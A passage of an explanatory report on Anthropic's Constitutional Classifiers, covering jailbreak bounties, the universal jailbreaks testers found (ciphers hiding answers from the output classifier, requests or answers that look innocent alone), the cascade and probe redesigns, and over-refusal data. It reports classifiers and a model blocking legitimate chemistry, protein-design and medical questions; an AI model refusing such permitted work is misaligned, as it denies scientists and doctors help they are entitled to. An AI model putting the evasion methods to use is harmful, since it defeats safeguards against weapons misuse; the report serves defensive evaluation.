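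Anthropic also offered no prize at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a user who asked whether the community was doing Anthropic's work for nothing so the company could make more profit. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly 11 hours per participant. Their results chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count seems to leave out anyone who tried but never passed it, and the number who tried was probably higher.

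For five days nobody passed all eight levels. On 9 February, as The Decoder (2025) reported, the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced that someone had done it, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The challenge closed the next day, and by then somebody had. Four entrants passed all eight levels:

- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass them all.
- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, passed with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.
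- Hunter Senft-Grupp passed with a method that Anthropic called borderline. It worked on the last question only with parts of the answer already supplied, and it needed real changes for some of the others.
- Andres Aldana also passed every level.

Tagliabue and Aldana used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised.

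The borderline case shows how much the count of universal jailbreaks depends on judgement. HackerOne describes a universal jailbreak as a single input that consistently gets past the defences, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes it as a technique that reliably works "regardless of the input prompt". Few methods would meet either description literally, since people nearly always adjust an attack to the question. Someone therefore has to decide how much adjustment to allow, and in this challenge that was Anthropic.

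The strategies reported to work best included codes and ciphers that hid answers from the output classifier. The input classifier had a rule against private languages that was meant to stop this. The success of these strategies was probably the week's most useful finding for the demo's designers, because it pointed to a weakness they already knew about and had only partly covered.

### When the grader refused to grade

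The challenge graded answers differently from the bounty. Claude compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail. Participants got the result immediately.

Anthropic's review found that the grader had refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on the fourth question. The grader was Claude, which presumably refused because it is trained to refuse harmful material. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 1% of the grader's refusals on question four would have been passes if they had used a helpful-only model as the grader and done more to convert disguised answers into plain English. Across all questions, 0.26% of the results would have changed.

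The grader's refusals probably had little effect on the outcome. Most people whose submissions it refused ran it again, and Anthropic later re-marked the work of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight. The bounty's grading problem was more serious because it affected the highest scores, and the team could find it only by reading the answers. In both tests, Anthropic built the language model that did the grading and also assessed its mistakes.

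### Whether real attackers would find it harder

Sharma and colleagues give two reasons why the challenge was easier than real misuse. First, the grader told participants straight away whether an answer was good enough, while a person who wanted to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could attack a fixed target. In ordinary use, Anthropic could investigate accounts that kept triggering the filters and update the classifiers once it found a weakness.

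The second reason depends on Anthropic noticing the attack. Someone who develops a jailbreak by trial and error will trigger the filters many times, so the company has a fair chance of noticing. But someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person may rarely or never trigger them.

Other features of the challenge made it harder than real misuse. Participants had a week to get answers to all eight questions that Anthropic had chosen. Real attackers can skip questions whose answers are in a library, ask the others in whatever order and form works best, and take months. They also don't need a universal jailbreak. Tagliabue and Aldana missed the $20,000 prize because they needed several jailbreaks, but they still got detailed answers to all eight questions.

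The prizes were also modest for this kind of work, and the bounty paper says that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. It also says that the participants represented only some of the people who might attack such a system, and that the bounty tested only a chatbot with preset questions.

The grader's help probably outweighs all these restrictions for a novice, who can't judge the answers alone. A trained chemist can judge them, and so needs the grader much less. The challenge is therefore better evidence about novices than experts, and it probably makes the system look weaker against novices than it was.

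### Why the two results don't conflict

The bounty and the challenge involved similar amounts of work, an estimated 4,720 hours and 3,700 hours, but the challenge took place over less time. Comparing hours with days therefore exaggerates the contrast between nobody finding a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of the bounty and somebody finding one within a week of the challenge. Chance could also account for some of the difference. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would still be about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

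The two tests also differed in nearly every important respect.

| | Bug bounty | February challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Early prototype | Later demo version |
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons only |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Who could take part | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Feedback | Pass or fail for each answer, one resubmission | Immediate marking, repeated attempts |
| Standard for an answer | Half the unguarded score on a checklist | Claude's judgement of shared detail |

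The immediate feedback in the challenge probably helped attackers most. Bounty participants had to file a report before learning which answers had passed, and could then try once more. In the challenge, people could change one thing, submit again and see at once whether it had helped, which made it much easier to improve an attack step by step.

The result also depends on the hardest one or two questions, because one bounty question can be several times as hard to crack as another and the goal was to answer them all. A different set of questions could turn a near miss into a full success against the same classifiers. Sharma and colleagues did not grade the same answers under both schemes, so nobody can say which was stricter.

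The classifiers also had to become less strict before public use, because the prototype refused 44% of requests. The post on the challenge doesn't give the demo's refusal rate, so it's impossible to tell how much of the attackers' success came from looser filters and how much from better attacks.

The bounty result therefore covers one very strict system, one set of questions and one group of people. The researchers claim only that no participant *found* a universal jailbreak. The challenge showed that skilled people could find one for the demo version with a few thousand hours of combined effort and a grader to guide them. Anthropic then offered more money. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited people to attack an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

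## Which universal jailbreaks were found later, and how was the system rebuilt?

Testers working for rewards like these broke the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes four successive versions of the system and how paid testers fared against each. The oldest version guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is probably the one from that bounty. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in it, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 did this for all eight questions, which makes them universal jailbreaks by the bounty's standard. Testers reported that these took 27 hours on average to find.

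Anthropic's announcement of the successor system mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first system, presumably the one from the February 2025 challenge, and leaves out these four.

More lenient classifiers may partly explain the poor result. In 2025, the team had allowed the classifiers to block up to 5% of harmless single-turn requests from WildChat. For the 2026 comparison, it set the thresholds so that they refused only 0.1% of WildChat requests. The constitution also covered all CBRN weapons, while the February demo had covered only chemical ones.

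The testers sent about 695,000 queries to this version. Cunningham and colleagues counted only accounts whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because some people may have joined the programme to use the model for other purposes.

### What the first design missed

In the original system, the input classifier scored the question before the model answered, and the output classifier scored the answer without the question. Testers found ways past both. In some attacks, the answer looked innocent without the question. For example, "Add half now and the rest in an hour" could come from a bread recipe or from harmful instructions, and a filter that receives only that sentence cannot tell which. In other attacks, the request looked innocent until the model started to answer it.

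The input classifier's rule against private codes covered only part of this gap, as the February 2025 challenge had already shown.

Attacks of this kind also damage the model's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four choices per question. The model got 74.2% right in normal use, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would get 25%, so the model did only slightly better than chance under the second attack.

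The team was more worried by the difference between the two attacks. If attacks vary this much in how badly they degrade the model's answers, someone can probably find one that degrades them less. The four universal jailbreaks support this worry, since with each one the model could still answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

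The first change was to give a single classifier both the question and the answer. This exchange classifier first scores the user's prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. As the model writes its answer, the classifier processes the new tokens in batches and scores each batch in the context of the conversation so far. It stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time. If the score passes the threshold, the answer stops.

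The new system took little extra work to build because the team found that its input classifier, made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also worked well on whole exchanges without any special training. For simplicity, the team dropped the separate output classifier, although the two could have run side by side. The new system cost about 50% more to run because a Haiku-sized model now had to process the answers that a smaller model had handled before.

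Using the input classifier unchanged carried the risk that it would judge exchanges mostly by the question. Lenin and colleagues had found that a filter given both question and answer can learn to do this, and Anthropic did nothing in training to prevent it. Such a classifier would have the most trouble with a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

Testers sent this version 226,000 queries and found two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of them universal. The universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find, compared with an earlier average of 27. But at the old system's rate, that many queries would also have produced about one universal jailbreak, and the 100 hours come from a single report. The underlying model also changed, with the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team doesn't think this matters much, because in its 2025 tests the whole system's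 robustness depended mostly on the strength of its classifiers.

### A cheap screen in front of an expensive one

Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. The third version therefore used a small internal model to score every exchange. If that model flagged an exchange, a larger classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it again and decided whether to block it.

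Anthropic compares this to passing a doubtful request up to a manager. A false alarm in the first stage doesn't affect the user, because the exchange only gets a second check. So the team could set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's own collection. This sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage, and users would have been refused all of those requests if the first stage had made the final decision.

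One weakness of this design, called a cascade, is that only the second stage can block an answer, and it never receives the exchanges that the first stage lets through. An attacker therefore has to fool only one of the stages, but would have to fool both if each could block an answer. The cascade can be at most as robust as its larger classifier would be if it ran on every exchange, and it gets close to that only if the first stage misses very little.

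Testers sent 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, each of which took 33 hours to find on average. The number found per query was almost the same as for the exchange classifier. No single attack in the bounty got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't name these experts, but they thank three organisations for attacking various versions of the classifiers: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models; its American counterpart, CAISI; and the research organisation FAR.AI.

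Testers from government bodies can also have advantages that bounty participants lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave them direct access to the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. If the experts in the footnote had this access, their success would overstate what an outsider could do with the same effort. Still, other people found several universal jailbreaks, so the cascade's bounty result shows only that bounty participants failed to find one.

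In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies said his team had worked with Anthropic to find, report and fix a number of attacks on the Constitutional Classifiers. He added that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

### Better rules for the bounty

Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two versions, and some of the changes address the problems of 2024. The first bounty paid nothing extra for an answer with more than half the detail an unguarded model would give. The new rules added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of that detail. If the bonuses compound, eight such answers would raise a tester's reward by nearly half.

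Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks than for attacks that answered only some of the questions. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions with their marking checklists to show them what a good answer looked like. It also gave testers free access to the guarded model through a special account and required them to document how they developed each attack.

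Cunningham and colleagues say that the sample questions made testing much more efficient. They still consider human testing essential, because a team that relies only on automated tests can end up with a classifier that does well on those tests but badly elsewhere.

### A classifier made from the model's own calculations

The small first-stage model used most of the cascade's computing. It needed about a third as much computing per exchange as the larger classifier, but it processed every exchange, while the larger one processed only a tenth. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore used as much computing as 33 runs of the larger classifier, and the second stage used 10 runs. The first stage's share was 33/43, or about 77%, which matches the figure that Cunningham and colleagues report. To save much more, they needed a first stage that used almost no computing.

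They got one by reusing calculations that the guarded model makes anyway. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses these to predict the next token and then normally discards them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that turns the activations into a score:

*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*

Here *ψₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, and *W* is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, *b*. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, not the guarded model. The formula 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts the score, *z*, into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, 4 means about 98%, and −4 means about 2%.

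Harmful exchanges tend to produce recognisable patterns in Claude's activations, sometimes before the model has written any of its answer. The probe looks for these patterns, which Anthropic describes as something like Claude's "gut intuitions".

### Smoothing over 16 tokens

A single word can produce a high score by accident. Since one flag is enough to send an exchange to the second stage, or to stop an answer, the team trained the probe on an average of the last 16 scores:

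*sₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in a chemistry lesson scores 8 and each of the 15 tokens before it scores −4, the average is (8 − 60) / 16 = −3.25, so the probe does not flag the text. A run of high scores would raise the average and trigger a flag.

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Much shorter or longer windows performed worse, perhaps because a long window dilutes a short harmful passage. In live use, the system replaces this average with a running one that gives more weight to recent tokens, so it has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

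### A loss that spares harmless openings

The probe's training data has one label per exchange, so an ordinary loss would again push the score for an ambiguous opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's penalty a weight:

*L* = *w*₁₆*B*₁₆ + *w*₁₇*B*₁₇ + … + *wₙBₙ*

*wₜ* = exp(*sₜ*) / [exp(*s*₁₆) + exp(*s*₁₇) + … + exp(*sₙ*)]

*Bₜ* is the same yes-or-no penalty as in the 2025 loss, but calculated from the smoothed score. The sum starts at token 16, the first token with a full window. The weights come from a standard function called softmax, so they add up to 1 and grow very quickly with the score. The full formula also divides each score by a "temperature", which controls how much the weights concentrate on the highest scores. The team set it to 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

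The table compares this loss with a plain average of the penalties. It uses invented scores for answers with only four scored tokens.

| Answer | Smoothed scores | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a harmless opening, caught at the end | −4, −4, −4, 4 | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmful, never caught | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, no false alarm | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
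| Harmless, one false alarm | −4, −4, −4, 4 | 1.02 | 4.01 |

In the first case, the probe correctly gives the harmless opening low scores and gives a high score once the harm appears. A plain average still gives a penalty of 3.02, because the three opening tokens are labeled "harmful" but have low scores. The weighted loss puts 99.9% of the weight on the last token, which reduces the penalty to 0.02. Training then no longer pushes the probe to raise its score on the harmless opening.

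The other rows show why this doesn't reward the probe for scoring everything as harmless. If the probe never raises its score on a harmful answer, all the tokens get equal weight and the penalty is 4.02. The penalty for a false alarm on a harmless answer is about four times what a plain average would give, which suits a system where one flag can cut off an answer.

The weight has to depend on how harmful a token looks, not just on how confident the probe is. If confident scores of −4 and 4 counted equally, the opening in the first row would again produce a large penalty.

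In the team's comparison, this loss did better than the 2025 losses, including the one that gradually shifted from direct scores to the cumulative maximum. Removing the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still.

### How well the probe works

The team tested the probe, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose data had not been used to train any classifier. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1% on WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This was better than the cascade's small first-stage model and almost as good as the much larger classifier made from Haiku 4.5. The probe needed activations from all layers to perform this well, and it flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did.

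The 1.4% may be too low. The team counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the user might already have received harmful content. It also cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test does not cover attacks that depend on longer ones. The exchanges presumably came from people who were attacking other classifiers and had no reason to try to fool a probe.

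The team's most useful finding was that the probe and the Haiku classifier made different mistakes. Combining two classifiers helps little if they miss the same attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. A likely reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's activations, while each external classifier processes the text afresh.

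Averaging the two scores stopped more attacks than using either score alone or a pair of external classifiers. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks it then tested on. This overstates the result, but probably only slightly, because equal weights did almost as well.

### The system that went into production

The final version uses the probe to screen every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

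*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, or about 88%, and the classifier gives it −3, or about 5%. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. In the earlier cascade, the second classifier's 5% alone would have decided the outcome. In the new system, a high probe score can still get an exchange blocked when the classifier scores the text as harmless, if the combined score passes the final threshold. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The new system uses a small fraction of the compute the first one needed.

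Anthropic argues that a probe is also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. This is plausible, but old attacks can't test it. Testing it requires people who are trying to beat a system that contains a probe.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and sent about 198,000 queries, or roughly one every half minute, which suggests that many testers used scripts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per query in this version than in any of the other three.

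The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on requiring an attack to answer all eight questions. The one high-risk attack must have answered six or seven, so it would arguably count under the definition in a footnote of the 2026 paper, which requires only that an attack work on "a majority of target queries". The wording in the 2025 paper was stricter, requiring a "vast majority".

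Cunningham and colleagues also report no results for the final system from the kind of outside experts who broke the cascade. The bounty found no universal jailbreak for the cascade either, so finding none for the final system is weaker evidence of robustness than it first appears.

### Faults outside the classifiers

A classifier also has to be running and correctly connected to block jailbreaks. As in the first bounty, the team found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, and they concluded that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement. The team recommends testing the system end to end in every environment where it runs.

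Anthropic later had failures of this kind outside its tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two, neither of which required anyone to defeat a classifier. The first is the one in the title. The second is a flaw that a few contractors exploited to reach Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, which ran there without the blocking biology classifiers.

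### What testers found later in 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack had taken months to develop, and Anthropic confirmed that it worked. The paper advised developers to monitor many interactions together.

Anthropic's 2024 plan included slower, more thorough checks of conversations after the fact. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" these checks because the results had not been actionable enough to justify the priority. The institute's advice was to look for patterns across many conversations, which is different from checking them one by one, so the decision doesn't directly contradict it. But both methods can reveal attacks that a filter misses during a conversation.

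According to the same report, Anthropic kept rebuilding the classifiers after first deploying them in May 2025, to make them more robust and to cut costs. It generally ran a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. By the time of the report, it was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. Testers worked on eight questions about biological weapons.

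In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported an outside test by FAR.AI, which estimated the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks in four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That is a rough minimum for the methods FAR.AI tried, and a determined group could afford to spend much more.

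Fable 5's result may also be partly due to its broad filters. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it started with a very broad biology classifier so that people could use the model while it continued to tune the filter. A broad classifier gives attackers fewer ways around it, but it also blocks more ordinary biology questions.

UK AISI has not announced another universal jailbreak of the classifiers since February, and none of the research posts it had listed by 23 November 2026 has a title that suggests one. This is weak evidence that there were none, because AISI also reports weaknesses to companies privately.

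The January paper had named automated red teaming as a way to improve the classifiers' training data. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people, using the bounties it had run on its biology classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The bounties covered eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

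Anthropic has so far given only this summary and has promised a fuller account. The comparison was question by question, so it doesn't establish that the system found a single strategy that worked on all eight questions. The company also hasn't said how detailed the winning answers were, or whether its system had information about the classifiers that the human testers lacked. Still, the result suggests that the best attacks people submitted to these bounties, even after months of paid work, were well short of the best possible.

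## What do the classifiers cost in computing and in refused legitimate requests?

A developer can make almost any filter harder to break by letting it block more. No one found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's 2024 prototype during its bug bounty, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and was expensive to run. Anthropic could not have sold a model like that, so it had to reduce both the computing the filters use and the number of legitimate requests they block.

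### From 44% to less than 1%

Sharma and colleagues reduced refusals mainly by giving the classifiers a much longer list of harmless topics, resetting the thresholds and training on more varied examples. When they applied this method to CBRN weapons, the prototype's subject, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. It also stopped more of the attacks replayed from the bounty than the prototype did, although the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. Over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, therefore depends partly on how accurate the classifiers are.

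The best-known estimate of added refusals comes from a version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. NeuronFeed's summary of Anthropic's announcement called this rise statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could explain it. The classifiers still added refusals, because a filter can block requests the model would have answered but cannot undo the model's own refusals. If all 19 were added blocks, the true rate of added refusals was probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

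The classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions. The team took 1,000 conversations from WildChat that a Claude model had labelled as chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase. The team did not check that each conversation was harmless, so some of the blocks may have been correct.

The classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the small classifiers lacked the chemistry knowledge to judge hard questions, and they expect the problem to shrink as models improve. Until it does, people who ask advanced chemistry questions are the most affected.

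### How the team estimated the 2025 computing cost

Sharma and colleagues estimated from token counts and prices that the classifiers add 23.7% to the computing Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs on its own. In 1,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai exchanges, the average input was about 19,323 tokens and the average answer about 607.

The team then applied Anthropic's list prices. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model behind both classifiers, cost $0.80 per million input tokens. For an average exchange, that gives:

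- guarded model: 5.80 cents for the input + 0.91 cents for the answer = 6.71 cents
- classifiers: 1.55 cents for the input + 0.05 cents for the answer = about 1.59 cents

The classifiers add 23.7% to the cost (1.59 divided by 6.71). Nearly all of this comes from the input classifier, because the inputs are much longer than the answers. The 2024 prototype used classifiers the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, so by the same calculation, its added cost was about 89%.

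Prices are only a rough measure of computing use. The team also assumed that the output classifier processes each finished answer in one pass. In use, it scores the answer token by token, which is less efficient, so the true figure was probably somewhat higher.

### The 40-fold saving

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four versions they tested for the 2026 system. They set the compute used by the last-generation design, which had separate input and output classifiers, to a baseline of 100.

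| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues' headline result is a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to their exchange classifier (150 / 3.5 is about 43). They state this baseline openly, but the exchange classifier was an intermediate step in the same project and used 50% more computing than the last-generation system it replaced. Compared with that earlier system, the reduction is 100 / 3.5, or about 29-fold, which is the better measure of how much less computing the new system uses than the old one.

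Moving from the exchange classifier to the cascade cut computing by a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier model with more efficient software accounted for a factor of about 3, and the two-stage design for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The linear probe, which reuses the guarded model's own activations, cut computing by a further factor of 8. For every 100 exchanges, the cascade used as much computing as about 43 runs of its larger classifier. The production system sends only 5.5 exchanges in 100 to that classifier, about an eighth of 43.

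This works because the probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers that each produce 4,096 activations per token. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

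Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to computing if it guarded Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage depends on the model, because the same filter adds proportionally less to a model that takes more computing to run. The team measured the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which takes less computing than Opus 4.0, so the percentage there was presumably higher. The 2025 figure of 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop to 1% is partly due to the change of model.

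### Why the old system has two refusal rates

Cunningham and colleagues give refusal rates for two versions of the earlier system, both built to the same design. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, while the more lenient CBRN version that the team built for the 2026 comparison had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

The units also differ, because the 2025 team counted conversations and the 2026 team counted queries. A conversation with ten queries gives a classifier ten chances to block something, so the same classifier would have a higher rate per conversation than per query.

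The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic announced is the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt last-generation system, the drop is about 32%. Most of the published improvement therefore came before the 2026 redesign, probably because of the more lenient thresholds.

The production system also refused a larger share of requests than the two versions before it. Its refusal rate was about 40%, or 0.014 percentage points, above the cascade's. The probe may be responsible, because it tends to flag harmless science questions. But the versions guarded different models at different times, so a change in what users were asking could also explain a gap this small.

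### Who gets blocked at 0.05%

Even when the refusal rate is very low, nearly all the blocked requests can be legitimate. At a rate of 0.05%, the classifiers block 500 of every million exchanges. Suppose ten of the million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifiers catch all ten. The other 490 blocked requests, or 98%, are legitimate.

The figure of ten real attempts is invented, but most blocks would fall on harmless requests as long as real attempts are rare. With 100 real attempts, the share would still be 80%. The example already assumes that the classifiers catch every real attempt, so the only way to lower this share is to block fewer harmless requests. With ten real attempts, even a block rate of 0.01% on harmless requests would mean that 90 of the 100 blocks were mistaken.

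This base-rate problem also limits how Anthropic can respond to a block. A single block is very weak evidence of bad intent, so closing accounts after one block would mostly punish innocent users. Repeated blocks on one account, or blocks combined with other information, are stronger evidence, but someone has to investigate them.

Investigation doesn't always settle whether a flagged request was an attempt or a false alarm, either. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic published in September. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus, and the classifiers flagged the request. Anthropic stressed that vaccine developers often use the same methods as people who want to engineer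 a dangerous pathogen. It withheld the researchers' names partly because exposure could harm legitimate work. Real cases therefore don't divide as neatly as the ten and the 490 do.

### What a low average means for a scientist

The average rate also depends on how many users ask about sensitive subjects. Suppose that one exchange in 100 concerns advanced biology or chemistry, and that the classifiers block 4% of those exchanges and 0.01% of the rest. The overall rate is

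0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.05%

The classifiers would then block one in 25 (4%) of a scientist's requests and one in 10,000 of everyone else's. These numbers are also invented, but 4% is close to the 3.4% that the 2025 classifiers added on chemistry conversations.

Blocks disrupt automated work more than chats. A researcher who gets a refusal in a chat can rephrase the question, but a program that calls a model at each stage of an analysis may stop. If each of ten stages had an independent 4% chance of being blocked, the analysis would finish only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66).

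Anthropic has acknowledged this in its advice to developers on the safety filters for Sonnet 4.5, the model on which it measured the 0.05% rate. It suggests that they avoid biological and chemical topics their application doesn't need, and that they have their software retry blocked requests on the older Sonnet 4. The first suggestion is workable for a shopping assistant that mentions vitamins, but not for a biology laboratory.

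### Protein designers

In *RefusalBench*, outside researchers Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with computational protein design. Each group of three requests set the same task for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

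The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's own API as elsewhere. If another company's model refused 5% of requests, odds 21 times as high would mean a refusal rate of about 53%. The estimate is imprecise because the study included only four Anthropic models. The plausible range was about 6 to 78 times when the researchers allowed for similarity between answers from the same model.

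Two findings suggest that a filter around the models produced most of these refusals. About 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. When the researchers changed the standing instructions, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 27 to 87 points for the other models.

A high refusal rate could still be justified if the refusals fell on the dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues check this with Youden's *J*, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here it amounts to

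*J* = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier Claude versions and was no better at detecting high-risk requests, so its additional refusals were apparently of harmless requests.

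One weakness of the measure is that it counts every refusal of a high-risk request as correct. Designing a protein that binds to a toxin is a plausible first step towards an antidote, and many people who ask for help with this are probably trying to make one. Legitimate researchers may therefore be refused more often than the scores indicate.

### Medical questions

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on medical exams and similar question sets in July. The researchers marked the answers against fixed keys and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

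| Question set | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA (tissue images) | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the text sets. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because of the 258 MedQA questions on which Fable 5 got no credit, through refusals or mistakes, the same 215 were answered correctly by each of the other three models. About 92% of Fable 5's MedQA refusals were on the basic-science part of the exam, while only 45% of the questions it answered came from that part. A filter for dangerous biology would be expected to have the most trouble there, since questions about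 how a toxin or a receptor works share much of their vocabulary with weapons research.

On RareBench, the researchers suspected that their wording, which cast the model as an adviser to a specialist, had caused the refusals. They resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases to Fable 5 in neutral language, and it still refused 1,011. Rephrasing, the usual advice to a blocked user, avoided a refusal in fewer than one case in ten.

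These are exam questions sent without any context, so the rates don't measure how often a working doctor would be refused. The tests also predate an August update in which Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out more harmless uses. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, in which the system hands a request to a less capable model, but it has not published comparable results for these exams.

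### Blocks that don't count as mistakes

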